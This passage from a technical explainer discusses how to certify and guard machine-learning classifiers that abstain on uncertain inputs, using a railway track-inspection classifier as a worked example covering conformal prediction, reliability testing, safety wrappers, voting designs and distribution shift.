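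The starting threshold must admit enough images to support the limit. A threshold of 0.9999 might admit only 100 images, which is too few to support a 1% limit even with no errors, and the procedure would stop before it reached a useful threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out thresholds that admit fewer than 25 images in their test, which had a limit of 15%. A 1% limit would require a minimum of 299 images.

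The same method can enforce several limits at once. The engineer calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the largest, so a threshold passes only if it passes the test for every limit. The railway could limit both missed defects and abstentions this way. The observed abstention rate would have to be somewhat below the limit, because 1,000 abstentions in 10,000 images give an upper bound of about 10.5%, which would fail a limit of 10%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that covers the error among accepted answers, the probability of acceptance and the usefulness of the result in a single guarantee.

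Some methods set thresholds without starting from a limit. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets a threshold for each class, and accepts it only if the withheld answers are not significantly more often right than wrong. A single threshold of 0.9 for the track classifier would fail this test, because 560 of the 1,000 withheld answers are right. A threshold of 0.8 would pass, with 340 right answers out of 700, but its selective error is 1.5%, which is over the railway's limit. The method suits users who have no limit in mind and consider withholding a right answer about as bad as accepting a wrong one.

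### What conformal prediction promises

Suppliers sometimes offer a guarantee from conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of classes instead of one. The engineer runs the classifier on labelled images and records the score it gives the correct class for each image. The engineer then sets a cut-off low enough that the correct class scores above it on the required share of these images. For a new image, the system returns every class that scores above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.3 and an image scores 0.6 for "sound", 0.35 for "cracked" and 0.05 for "fastener missing", the system returns "sound or cracked".

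*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the guarantee as

$$P\bigl(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\mathcal{C}(X)$ is the set returned for input $X$ and $\alpha$ is the permitted share of sets that lack the correct class. It holds for any classifier, however poor, as long as the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. A poor classifier simply produces larger sets. (Researchers call this property "marginal coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of inputs answered.)

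A railway would naturally act on the sets that contain a single class and treat the rest as abstentions, but the guarantee does not limit the error rate among those single answers to $\alpha$. That rate can be as high as $\alpha$ divided by the share of images that get a single answer. Suppose the sets contain the correct class for 99% of 10,000 images, so 100 sets are wrong. Of the 10,000 sets, 4,000 have one class and the others have two or three. The larger sets are less likely to be wrong because they include more classes. If all 100 errors fall on the 4,000 single answers, 2.5% of those answers are wrong.

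Because a 99% guarantee is an average over all track images, the error rate can be higher for rare classes. Defects are so rare that even a program that labels every image "sound" would meet the guarantee. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a railway with an unlucky set may fall below 99%.

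Several methods narrow the gap. An engineer can calibrate each class separately, which again requires enough defects. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the guarantee to groups that the user specifies. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can extend it exactly to every individual input without further assumptions. They found that the share of wrong sets varies with the classifier's confidence, and they adjust the sets using that confidence and a second measure of how far to trust it. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) produces more single answers for the same overall guarantee. The railway would then have fewer abstentions, but it would still have no separate limit on errors among the answers it acts on.

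*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) does address those errors. It takes the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the labelled data and derives a guarantee from how little that threshold would move if one example changed. This guarantee limits the average error over many possible calibration sets, whereas Learn Then Test limits the chance that the railway's own threshold breaks the limit, which is closer to what a certifier of one system needs to know.

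### Certifying each group separately

A classifier that meets its limit on the whole network may still exceed it in tunnels or on one type of rail. If the railway wants proof for each of 50 groups, with a 95% chance that no certificate is wrong, the Bonferroni correction allows each certificate a 0.001 probability of being wrong.

Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered cases this takes. They assume a 10% limit on selective error and require an 80% chance that a group that meets the limit will pass.

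| Groups | True selective error | Answered cases needed per group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to 50 multiplies the cases needed per group by only 2.5, though the total grows from 179 to 22,500. Shrinking the margin between the true error and the limit from five percentage points to one multiplies the cases needed per group by 30, which brings the total for 50 groups to about 670,000.

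The same is true of the track classifier when it is treated as a single group. If its true selective error is 0.67%, the test needs about 5,000 answers to give it an 80% chance of passing a 1% limit, and about 26,000 to give it the same chance with a 0.8% limit. A supplier who aims for an error only just below the limit will probably fail the test or have to pay for a very large one.

The classifier may still be safe to use on a group that fails to get a certificate, since the railway may just have too few images of that group. But it would have to abstain on those images, so a shortage of test data creates extra work for the inspectors. Priye and colleagues measured this loss of automation in several applications. One was a language model that calls software tools, which could act freely when the required accuracy was 70% but hardly at all when it was 90%.

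One remedy is to merge groups, so that each certificate rests on more cases. This is risky if the groups differ, because a certificate for "tunnels and stations" would cover only the combined error, and the error in tunnels alone could exceed the limit. When Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within the natural categories of requests to a voice assistant, the share of requests they could certify fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. They still advise keeping groups separate where law, fairness or meaning requires it.

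Another remedy is to keep the groups intact and divide the permitted failure probability unequally, giving more to groups that are close to passing. In simulations, this raised the certified share by 3.8 percentage points when the true error rates were known and by 1.1 points when the planner had to estimate them. The railway would have to choose the division before the certification test.

### The least possible abstention rate

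Some limits are out of reach at an acceptable abstention rate, and a railway can find this out before it runs any of these tests. Let $\mu$ be the classifier's error rate without abstention, $\alpha$ the limit on selective error and $A$ the abstention rate. In the best case the score ranks perfectly and the classifier withholds only wrong answers. Wrong answers then make up $\mu - A$ of all inputs, and answers of any kind make up $1 - A$. The limit requires

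$$\frac{\mu - A}{1 - A} \le \alpha, \quad \text{so} \quad A \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

Kotte derives this floor for a wider class of errors and stresses that a tighter statistical bound or more calibration data cannot lower it.

The track classifier has a base error of 5%. To meet a limit of 1%, it must abstain on at least 4.0% of images. To reach the selective error it actually achieved, 0.67%, it needed to abstain on at least 4.4%, but it abstained on 10%. The excess of 5.6 percentage points consists almost entirely of the 560 correct answers it withheld. When answers are simply right or wrong, Kotte attributes this excess to the score's imperfect ranking. A better score could therefore reduce abstentions from 10% towards 4.4%, but going lower would require a more accurate classifier.

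Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network was further above its minimum abstention rate. With a base error of 6.5% and a limit of 1%, it could have abstained on as little as 5.5% of images, but it abstained on 21%. Part of the gap arose because they demanded very high assurance, which forced them to choose a stricter threshold than the true error required.

For weaker models, the floor on abstention can rule out a project. In one set of results from Jürgens and colleagues, the first choice of molecule was right only 13% of the time. Limiting errors to at most 10% of the accepted answers would require withholding at least 85% of all answers, even with a perfect confidence score. In a similar case reported by Kotte, language models had an average error of 80% on a set of factual questions, so a 10% limit would require abstaining on at least 78% of them.

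### Failure rates too low to test

Testing can show that a classifier meets the 1% limit on missed defects, but many safety requirements are too strict for a practical test. The driverless freight train described earlier is allowed to miss only about one obstacle in 830,000. To show with 95% assurance that it meets this limit, the detector would have to encounter about 2.5 million obstacles without missing one. One train encountering two obstacles a day would need about 3,400 years. A fleet of 1,000 trains could finish the test in under three and a half years, but only if nobody changed the software during that time.

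Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how general this problem is. They consider an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and has watched it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of another $t_0$ hours without failure is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion of them, which takes about 114,000 years. Civil aircraft do have requirements of this order. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

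Simulation can greatly speed up testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test can recognise a wrong answer. For a classifier, the second depends on the labels. If inspectors mislabel one defect in 1,000, a test that relies on their labels cannot establish a miss rate of one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit on what tests can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What is feasible depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

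A safety case can draw on other evidence, such as the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects. Retraining a classifier on new images raises the same difficulty.

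Mathematical proofs can help too, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. For the track classifier, someone would first have to define formally what a crack looks like.

### Adding prior evidence cautiously

Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with a test. The assessor states how likely various failure rates seemed before the test, as a probability distribution called the prior, and then updates it with the results. But few assessors can honestly state a whole distribution, and the conclusion can depend on the parts they made up.

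Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the worst result.

Suppose an assessor of the track classifier has evidence from another railway and is 90% sure, before the test, that the miss rate is at most 0.5%. The worst case consistent with this is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is just over the limit of 1%. After $n$ defects without a miss, the probability that the classifier meets the limit is at least

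$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.995^n}{0.9 \times 0.995^n + 0.1 \times 0.99^n}.$$

This reaches 95% at 149 defects, half the 299 that the test alone requires. With weaker evidence the saving disappears.

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.5% | Defects needed without a miss |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 585 |
| 80% | 310 |
| 90% | 149 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no test, so a certifier should examine the grounds for the prior at least as closely as the test results. The 95% here is the assessor's probability that this classifier meets the limit, whereas the Clopper-Pearson figure describes how rarely the test passes one that doesn't. Because the two figures measure different things, 80% prior confidence can require slightly more defects than no prior.

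For autonomous vehicles, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the failure-free mileage needed to a feasible amount. The prior has to be stronger when the permitted failure is rarer. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

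In the worst case, a single miss reduces the conservative confidence to zero. The assessor's 90% confidence might have rested entirely on the possibility that the classifier never misses, and one miss rules that out. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the assessor can prevent this with evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect. Evidence that a classifier is not perfect should be easy to supply.

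Salako and Muhammad also measured how much the choice of prior affects the number of failure-free demands an assessor needs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. With a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602. If the assessor commits only to that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rates and assumes the worst within each range, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the requirement becomes about 9,200 with the full prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 with the partial one.

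All these calculations assume that test results are independent, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from this can have a large effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) therefore allows the assessor to be uncertain about independence as well as the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the prior evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can eventually lower the conservative confidence. One possible explanation is that a long run of successes is also consistent with a system that fails slightly too often, but in clusters. A track classifier that misses defects only on wet rail would produce such a run throughout a dry summer. Assessors are advised to gather enough other evidence before operational testing begins.

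## System designs that turn wrong answers into abstentions

A railway whose classifier lets through too many wrong answers can train a better one, or keep the one it has and add checks that withhold more of those answers. Khokhar and colleagues, at the University of Florence and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call the classifier combined with its checks a fail-controlled classifier. It can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain, and the engineer judges it mainly by how many of the original errors it withholds. An ideal one would withhold all of them and nothing else. The track classifier with its threshold of 0.9 is a simple example. It withholds 88% of its errors, but only 44% of the answers it withholds are wrong.

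### Nine designs

Khokhar and colleagues describe nine designs, most of which adapt older methods for making critical software safe.

| Design | What decides whether the system answers | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | A measure of trust computed during classification, such as distance from the boundary between classes | Errors far from the boundary |
| Watchdog timer | Whether the running time is normal | Errors made in normal time |
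| Input check | Whether the input seems damaged, manipulated or unfamiliar | Errors on clear, familiar inputs |
| Output check | The confidence score, or how evenly the scores spread over the classes | Errors with high scores |
| Safety wrapper | Inputs, outputs and sometimes internal signals together | Errors that leave no sign in any of these |
| Recovery blocks | Several classifiers in sequence, until one is confident | A confident error by any classifier that runs |
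| Voting | Whether enough classifiers agree | Errors that enough of them share |
| Weighted voting | The same, with more weight for some classifiers | Errors by the heavily weighted ones |
| Stacking | Another trained classifier that combines the answers and trust scores of the rest | Patterns of error missing from its training data |

The watchdog timer adds almost no work and suits any classifier. It can reveal failing hardware or malicious software that slows the computer. But it doesn't catch a misread crack, because misreading a crack takes no longer than reading it correctly. The engineer also has to change the time limit whenever the hardware changes.

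An input check can abstain before the classifier runs. Some versions also repair the image with a network that removes noise by compressing and reconstructing it. This is risky for track inspection because the network may remove a hairline crack along with the noise, making a cracked rail look sound. An input check can also reject slightly damaged images that the classifier would have read correctly.

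If the supplier discloses how the classifier works inside, a safety wrapper can do more, such as compare the activity of a network's neurons with their usual patterns. Otherwise, it has to rely on inputs, outputs and extra runs of the classifier.

### One image through recovery blocks

Suppose the railway puts three track classifiers in sequence, each with a threshold of 0.9, and photographs a rail with a dark line across it.

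| Classifier | Answer | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---:|---|
| A | Cracked | 0.62 | The system withholds the answer and runs B |
| B | Sound | 0.84 | The system withholds the answer and runs C |
| C | Sound | 0.93 | The system passes the rail as sound |

If C had also scored below 0.9, the image would have gone to the fallback. If A had scored 0.95, B and C would never have run. The sequence discards A's answer of "cracked" once C is confident. A vote that required two confident answers to agree would have abstained.

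Recovery blocks cannot let through fewer wrong answers than their first classifier would alone, because nothing checks the first classifier's answers. They can only reduce abstentions, usually while adding some errors. Suppose a second classifier answers 600 of the 1,000 images that the track classifier abstains on, and gets 30 of them wrong. The abstention rate falls from 10% to 4%, but the number of wrong answers let through rises from 60 to 90. The selective error is then 0.94%, too close to a 1% limit to pass the certification test described earlier.

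Khokhar and colleagues therefore advise putting classifiers that make few errors and abstain often at the start of the sequence, and those that seldom abstain at the end. They also recommend running fast classifiers early. If each run takes 40 milliseconds and the first classifier abstains on 10% of images, a sequence of two averages 44 milliseconds per image. But a system with a fixed deadline has to allow 80 milliseconds, because both classifiers may have to run.

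### How the designs were tested

Khokhar and colleagues tested seven of the nine designs. They left out the timer because its results depend on the hardware, and the self-checking classifier because common software libraries don't provide one.

The experiments used six datasets. Three contained measurements: network traffic with attacks (CICIDS18), records of errors in a computer system (ARANCINO) and metro data with air and oil leaks (MetroPT). On these, the classifiers only had to separate normal from abnormal. The other three contained images of flowers in nine classes, facial expressions in seven and food in ten.

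The classifiers trained on the measurements were naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees, and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forests and XGBoost). The image classifiers were four neural networks: AlexNet, DenseNet121, VGG11 and InceptionV3. Separate classifiers checked the inputs, and the output check withheld any answer scored below 0.8. The safety wrapper combined the input and output checks and abstained if either raised an alarm.

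To simulate unknown conditions in the measurements, they left some attacks and faults out of the training data but kept them in the test data. The metro classifiers, for instance, were trained without examples of oil leaks. For the images, they used rotation, colour changes, noise, generative networks and the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. By their count, unknown inputs made up between 8% and 20% of each test set.

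### When each check worked

These results are for the random forest, with Extra Trees, another combination of decision trees, as its input check. Each pair gives the residual error rate, then the abstention rate.

| Data | Errors without checks | Input check | Output check | Safety wrapper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Network attacks | 12.3% | 2.6% / 22.2% | 12.3% / 0.1% | 2.5% / 22.3% |
| Metro faults | 12.6% | under 0.1% / 12.6% | 12.6% / 0.1% | under 0.1% / 12.6% |
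| Computer errors | 6.2% | 1.8% / 6.6% | 5.6% / 2.9% | 1.4% / 9.2% |

The input check did best on the metro data, where it withheld 99.8% of the wrong answers and almost no right ones. Unknown oil leaks made up 12% of that test, close to both the error rate and the abstention rate, and the check withheld the answers for all of them. The random forest must therefore have misclassified nearly every oil leak and almost nothing else. An input check works well when, as here, the unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the classifier gets wrong. On the network data, the random forest correctly classified many of the inputs that the check rejected, so only 44% of the withheld answers were wrong.

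The input checks were trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, so their success depends on how closely their training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs in the test, and a railway can't collect examples of every unfamiliar input in advance.

The output check failed here mainly because a threshold of 0.8 affects classifiers differently. On the network data, it withheld 0.1% of the random forest's answers but 62% of those from logistic regression. It withheld none from the decision tree, which always gives a score of 1. In earlier experiments from 2024, Khokhar and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each classifier, at the score below which 15% of its validation answers fell. This cut the random forest's errors on the network data from 12.3% to 3.9%. The system abstained on 9.7% of the data, and 87% of those abstentions replaced wrong answers. On the metro data,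 11.4% of answers were still wrong. The random forest gave high scores to its wrong answers about oil leaks, so adjusting the threshold could catch few of them.

On images, the ranking of the two checks reversed. Averaged over the three collections, DenseNet with an input check abstained on 3.2% of images and let through 18.1% wrong answers. With an output check, it abstained on 32.7% and let through 5.1%. Adding an input check to InceptionV3's output check reduced wrong answers only from 6.5% to 6.4%, while abstentions rose from 27.9% to 29.7%.

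Low error rates on images could require many abstentions. In the 2024 experiments, AlexNet misclassified 41% of a collection of small photographs. The most cautious wrapper cut this to 14% but abstained on just over half the images.

### What the combined designs added

Voting let through the fewest wrong answers overall, on both measurements and images. Recovery blocks kept about as many right answers as the random forest alone, but turned fewer errors into abstentions than voting did. Khokhar and colleagues tried a cautious version of recovery blocks, which could abstain if no member was confident, and another that ended with a classifier that seldom or never abstained.

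Stacking was the only design that increased the number of right answers. Its final classifier learned that the input was usually abnormal when the other classifiers abstained, so it answered "abnormal" instead of abstaining. Stacking was almost perfectly accurate on the metro data as a result, but it did poorly on images, where an abstention does not indicate any particular class.

Every unknown input in the measurements was an attack, an error or a fault, which gave stacking an advantage because it treats unfamiliar inputs as abnormal. On a railway, an unfamiliar photograph might show a defect or just fresh paint, so the same approach would produce false alarms.

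Khokhar and colleagues also measured how often each design abstained on the unknown inputs alone.

| Design | Network attacks | Computer errors | Metro faults | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input check | 83% | 82% | 100% | 99% | 83% | 86% |
| Output check | 0% | 4% | 0% | 90% | 32% | 26% |
| Safety wrapper | 78% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Recovery blocks, cautious | 73% | 48% | 98% | 82% | 19% | 12% |
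| Recovery blocks, last member seldom abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 17% | 11% |
| Voting | 83% | 82% | 100% | 90% | 37% | 25% |
| Weighted voting | 78% | 49% | 98% | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Stacking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 22% | 20% |

Judging by the measurements, the wrapper withheld less than the input check because it used a weaker checker. Khokhar and colleagues treat 100% as the ideal in every column, although a classifier may well classify a rotated flower correctly.

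The image figures also seem inconsistent. If a fifth of the images were unknown and the input check abstained on at least 83% of those, it must have abstained on at least 17% of all images, but its average abstention rate was 3.2%. The two sets of results probably come from different mixtures of altered images, so the table is weak evidence for how an input check would perform on a railway's photographs.

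Khokhar and colleagues conclude that an input check suits systems that can tolerate more abstentions, and that recovery blocks are better if accuracy is the priority. The advice on input checks fits the results for measurement data but not for images, where the input check abstained least and left the most errors. Recovery blocks make sense when a system can tolerate few abstentions. A railway whose main concern is missed cracks would do better to start with voting or a safety wrapper, and then measure whether its fallback can handle the abstentions.

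### SPROUT

In 2023, Zoppi and colleagues introduced SPROUT, a safety wrapper that combines the uncertainty measures described earlier. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues extended it and tested it on 35 datasets in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (2026).

SPROUT calculates several measures for each answer, including the highest class probability, agreement with other classifiers, and how well a network can reconstruct the input. Another trained classifier, the adjudicator, uses these measures to predict whether the answer is wrong. Because the adjudicator receives only the measures, not the input, one trained on some tasks can be used on others. Khokhar and colleagues tested this by training an adjudicator on 26 datasets of measurements and applying it to five others, then repeating the test with different splits. For images, they trained on three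 datasets and tested on the fourth.

In SPROUT's best case, logistic regression was wrong on 22.63% of the inputs in a collection of network attacks, and SPROUT withheld every error while abstaining on 22.64% of the inputs. Its checks included a comparison with XGBoost, which is usually a stronger classifier. If a checker is that much better than the classifier it checks, the engineer could use the checker instead.

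SPROUT reduced AlexNet's errors on food images from 16.7% to 3.3% and caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10, but it helped only slightly with images of flowers and faces. It at least halved the errors of classifiers trained without labels.

The ordinary confidence score, which is the highest class probability, had surprisingly little influence on the adjudicator's decisions about measurement data, with less than 3% of the total importance. On images it had 18%, while agreement with five other networks had 48%. These checks made classification four to five times slower, so the full version may be too slow for a moving train. An engineer can leave out the slow measures, but on images that would remove the most useful one, agreement with the other networks.

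Relying on agreement also fails when an image misleads all six networks in the same way, because their agreement makes the wrong answer look safe.

### Why several classifiers fail together

The double fault measures this danger. It is the share of inputs that two classifiers both answer wrongly.

Suppose a second track classifier also lets through 60 wrong answers in 10,000, and the system answers only if the two agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about

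$$10{,}000 \times 0.006 \times 0.006 = 0.36$$

images. If the double fault were 0.4%, both would be wrong on 40. The system would catch those where the two gave different wrong answers, but if both always called a cracked rail "sound", it would still let through 40 of the original 60.

The image experiments show this overlap. With output checks, DenseNet still let through wrong answers on 5.1% of images and InceptionV3 on 6.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3% of images, but Khokhar and colleagues measured a double fault of about 4%. InceptionV3 was therefore also wrong on roughly four in five of the images that DenseNet got wrong. These figures are averages over three image collections, and differences in difficulty between the collections could raise the overlap expected by chance, but to at most 1%.

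The two models also tended to abstain on the same images. DenseNet abstained on 33% of images, InceptionV3 on 28%, and both on 23%. If they were arranged as recovery blocks with DenseNet first, InceptionV3 would abstain on about 70% of the images passed to it.

Redundant classifiers can share errors because some images are blurred and hard for all of them, or because they learned the same wrong answer from mislabeled training data. The networks in these experiments also all started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have led them to share more errors.

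Sharing a checker can have the same effect. Two of the designs for measurements used different main classifiers, XGBoost and a random forest, but the same type of input check. They let through 2.6% and 2.7% wrong answers, nearly all of them the same, and disagreed on only 1% of inputs. Both designs voted in the five-member voting design, so its five votes amounted to little more than four independent ones.

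Disagreement alone is a poor guide to choosing members, because a classifier can disagree with the others by being wrong more often. Khokhar and colleagues found the most disagreement in pairs that included one of the weaker classifiers. An engineer should look for a low double fault among classifiers that are each reasonably accurate, and measure it on the cases that matter, because two track classifiers could have a low double fault over all images and still miss the same cracks.

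### Defence in depth

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that engineers place as little trust as possible in the learned component. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with efforts to make the component itself trustworthy through careful training and testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is not enough for a system that must fail only very rarely. Engineers of conventional software support test results with a detailed understanding of how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because training produces the inner workings by experiment and leaves them opaque. In their view, engineers therefore can't show that a machine learning component avoids errors, and must surround it with guards that detect and contain them. Engineers have long used similar methods to put off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin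 into critical systems.

A guard should preferably be simple enough for conventional assurance. For example, a short program could compare each answer with the maintenance records and withhold any answer of "sound" where a crack has been recorded but not repaired, since cracks do not heal. The program does not use image recognition, so blur and glare cannot affect it, but it can only help with known defects.

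The main objection, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept, is that guards can have weaknesses of their own. Many guards have to perceive the world, which may itself require machine learning. The input checks in the image experiments were also neural networks, and could fail on the same inputs as the main network. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using different kinds of guard, limiting each to a narrow range of conditions, and guarding the learned ones with simpler systems until the last layer is conventionally engineered.

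No conventional program can reliably find a hairline crack in a photograph of a track, so the last layer of a track inspection system would have to use something else, such as an ultrasound reading or a speed limit that makes an undetected crack less dangerous.

It may also be impractical to give the learned component no credit. With 5,000 dangerous defects a year and five tolerable misses, the other safeguards would have to catch 99.9% of all defects, and a railway with safeguards that good would have little need for the classifier. If the classifier meets its limit of 50 misses, the other safeguards need to catch only 90% of those misses. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by describing a spectrum, on which the engineer chooses how much credit to give the learned component and must justify that choice.

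More layers do not always make a system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many serious failures come from unexpected interactions among parts that each work as specified. For example, the input check that removes noise could erase a crack from an image of a rail while cleaning it as intended. The classifier would then correctly read the cleaned image as a sound rail, and the crack would go unreported.

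### Answering with a broader class

When the classifier can't choose between two types of crack, adding their scores, as described earlier, can avoid an abstention. The engineer can extend this by arranging all the classes in a hierarchy. The system then gives the most specific answer whose total score passes the threshold.

Suppose one image gets these scores:

| Class | Score |
|---|---:|
| Hairline crack | 0.48 |
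| Open crack | 0.30 |
| Fastener missing | 0.16 |
| Sound | 0.06 |

No single class reaches 0.9, and the two types of crack together reach only 0.78. All the defects together reach 0.94, so the system answers "defective". The railway can send a crew immediately, though the crew won't know which parts to bring. The group at the top of the hierarchy contains every class, so its total is always 1. Answering with that group gives no information, so it amounts to an abstention.

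A group such as "sound or hairline crack" would not help the railway decide whether trains may run, so the hierarchy should not include it. If the classifier scored "sound" and "hairline crack" at 0.5 each, only the top-level group would contain both, and the system would have to abstain. Broader answers therefore prevent abstentions mainly when the classifier confuses one defect with another.

Broad answers also complicate testing. A supplier could raise its system's measured accuracy by having it answer "defective" whenever the type of defect was hard to determine, so the railway should count broad and specific answers separately and set a limit for each. The system can also give the wrong group a high total score when an image is unfamiliar, so it still needs an input check and the option to abstain.

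## When conditions in use differ from the test data

The track classifier's selective error of 0.67% is an average over its test images, so it holds in use only while the railway photographs a similar mixture of track. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test images showed wet rail, where the classifier makes more mistakes:

| Rail | Test images | Answered | Wrong answers let through | Selective error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
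| Dry | 9,000 | 8,200 | 30 | 0.37% |
| Wet | 1,000 | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |

In a rainy autumn, half of all images might show wet rail. Even if the classifier does exactly as well as before on each kind of rail, its selective error rises to 1.95%, almost twice the railway's 1% limit. Its abstention rate rises from 10% to 14.4%. The classifier exceeds the error limit when more than 21% of images show wet rail.

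Engineers call such a difference between test data and conditions in use "distribution shift". The bound from the certification test applies only to the mixture of cases in the test data, and a larger test would only measure that mixture more precisely. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the software company Daedalean, therefore makes performance guarantees conditional on test data and operational data coming from the same distribution.

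### Why scores stay high on unfamiliar images

Training doesn't specifically teach a network to lower its confidence on unfamiliar images, so a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low may still label them. The network learns only the features that separate the classes it knows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently call it a cat.

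The last layer can make this worse. Suppose a faint crack gives "cracked" a logit 2 higher than "sound", for a score of 0.88. The logits are weighted sums of features, so a feature three times as strong can raise the difference to 6 and the score to 0.998. A stripe of fresh black paint might therefore get a higher score for "cracked" than any real crack. A crack packed with snow could get an equally high score for "sound", which is far more dangerous.

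Rabanser found that as inputs shift further from the training data, abstention gradually stops separating the cases a classifier can handle from those it can't, and more of the classifier's confident answers are wrong.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | What stays the same | Example on the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | The correct class for any given image | Wet rail, or a new camera |
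| Changed class frequencies | The appearance of each class | More cracks after a hard winter |
| New classes | The known classes, but none of them fits | A type of defect missing from the list |
| Deliberate manipulation | Nothing the railway can rely on | Someone alters the images or the classifier |

When only the inputs change, a right answer still exists, and the railway would usually rather have a classifier that gives that answer than one that abstains. Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs can conflict with this aim. Li, Lu and colleagues used a common method, training a network to give low confidence on a collection of unrelated images, and its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes dropped by more than 10%.

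If an image shows a new class, every specific answer is wrong, so the classifier should abstain. Manipulation is harder to guard against because the attacker can choose images that pass the checks. Rabanser shows that manipulated confidence scores can hide errors as well as deny service. A statistical bound offers no protection here because an attacker does not choose images at random.

### More defects than in the test

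A change in class frequency can cause a system to exceed a safety limit even when the classifier works as tested. Suppose a hard winter raises the share of images that show a defect from 0.5% to 2%, and the cracks look the same as before. The classifier still misses 1% of defects. At that rate of defects, the railway photographs 20,000 a year, and the classifier misses 200. The second inspection catches 90% of those and leaves 20 undetected, four times the five that the railway can tolerate. The classifier would have to miss no more than 0.25% of defects to meet the original target.

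The scores lose their calibration as well. If $q$ is the probability of a defect according to the old score, and the share of defects goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the correct probability $q'$ follows from

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

The last factor is 4.06 here. An answer of "sound" scored at 0.999 used to carry a 0.1% chance of a defect and now carries 0.4%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the railway has to raise the threshold for "sound" from 0.999 to 0.99975, which will cause more abstentions.

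The railway can estimate the new share of defects from the share of images the classifier flags, without labelling any images. If the classifier flags 90% of defects and 0.5% of sound rails, it flags 0.95% of all images when 0.5% of them show defects, and 2.29% when 2% do. But both this estimate and the formula fail if winter cracks look different from the cracks in the test.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

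Many detectors measure an image's distance from the training data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, since a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The detector instead compares features, which are the values the network computes just before its last layer. It can flag an image whose nearest training images are far away, or use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

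$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

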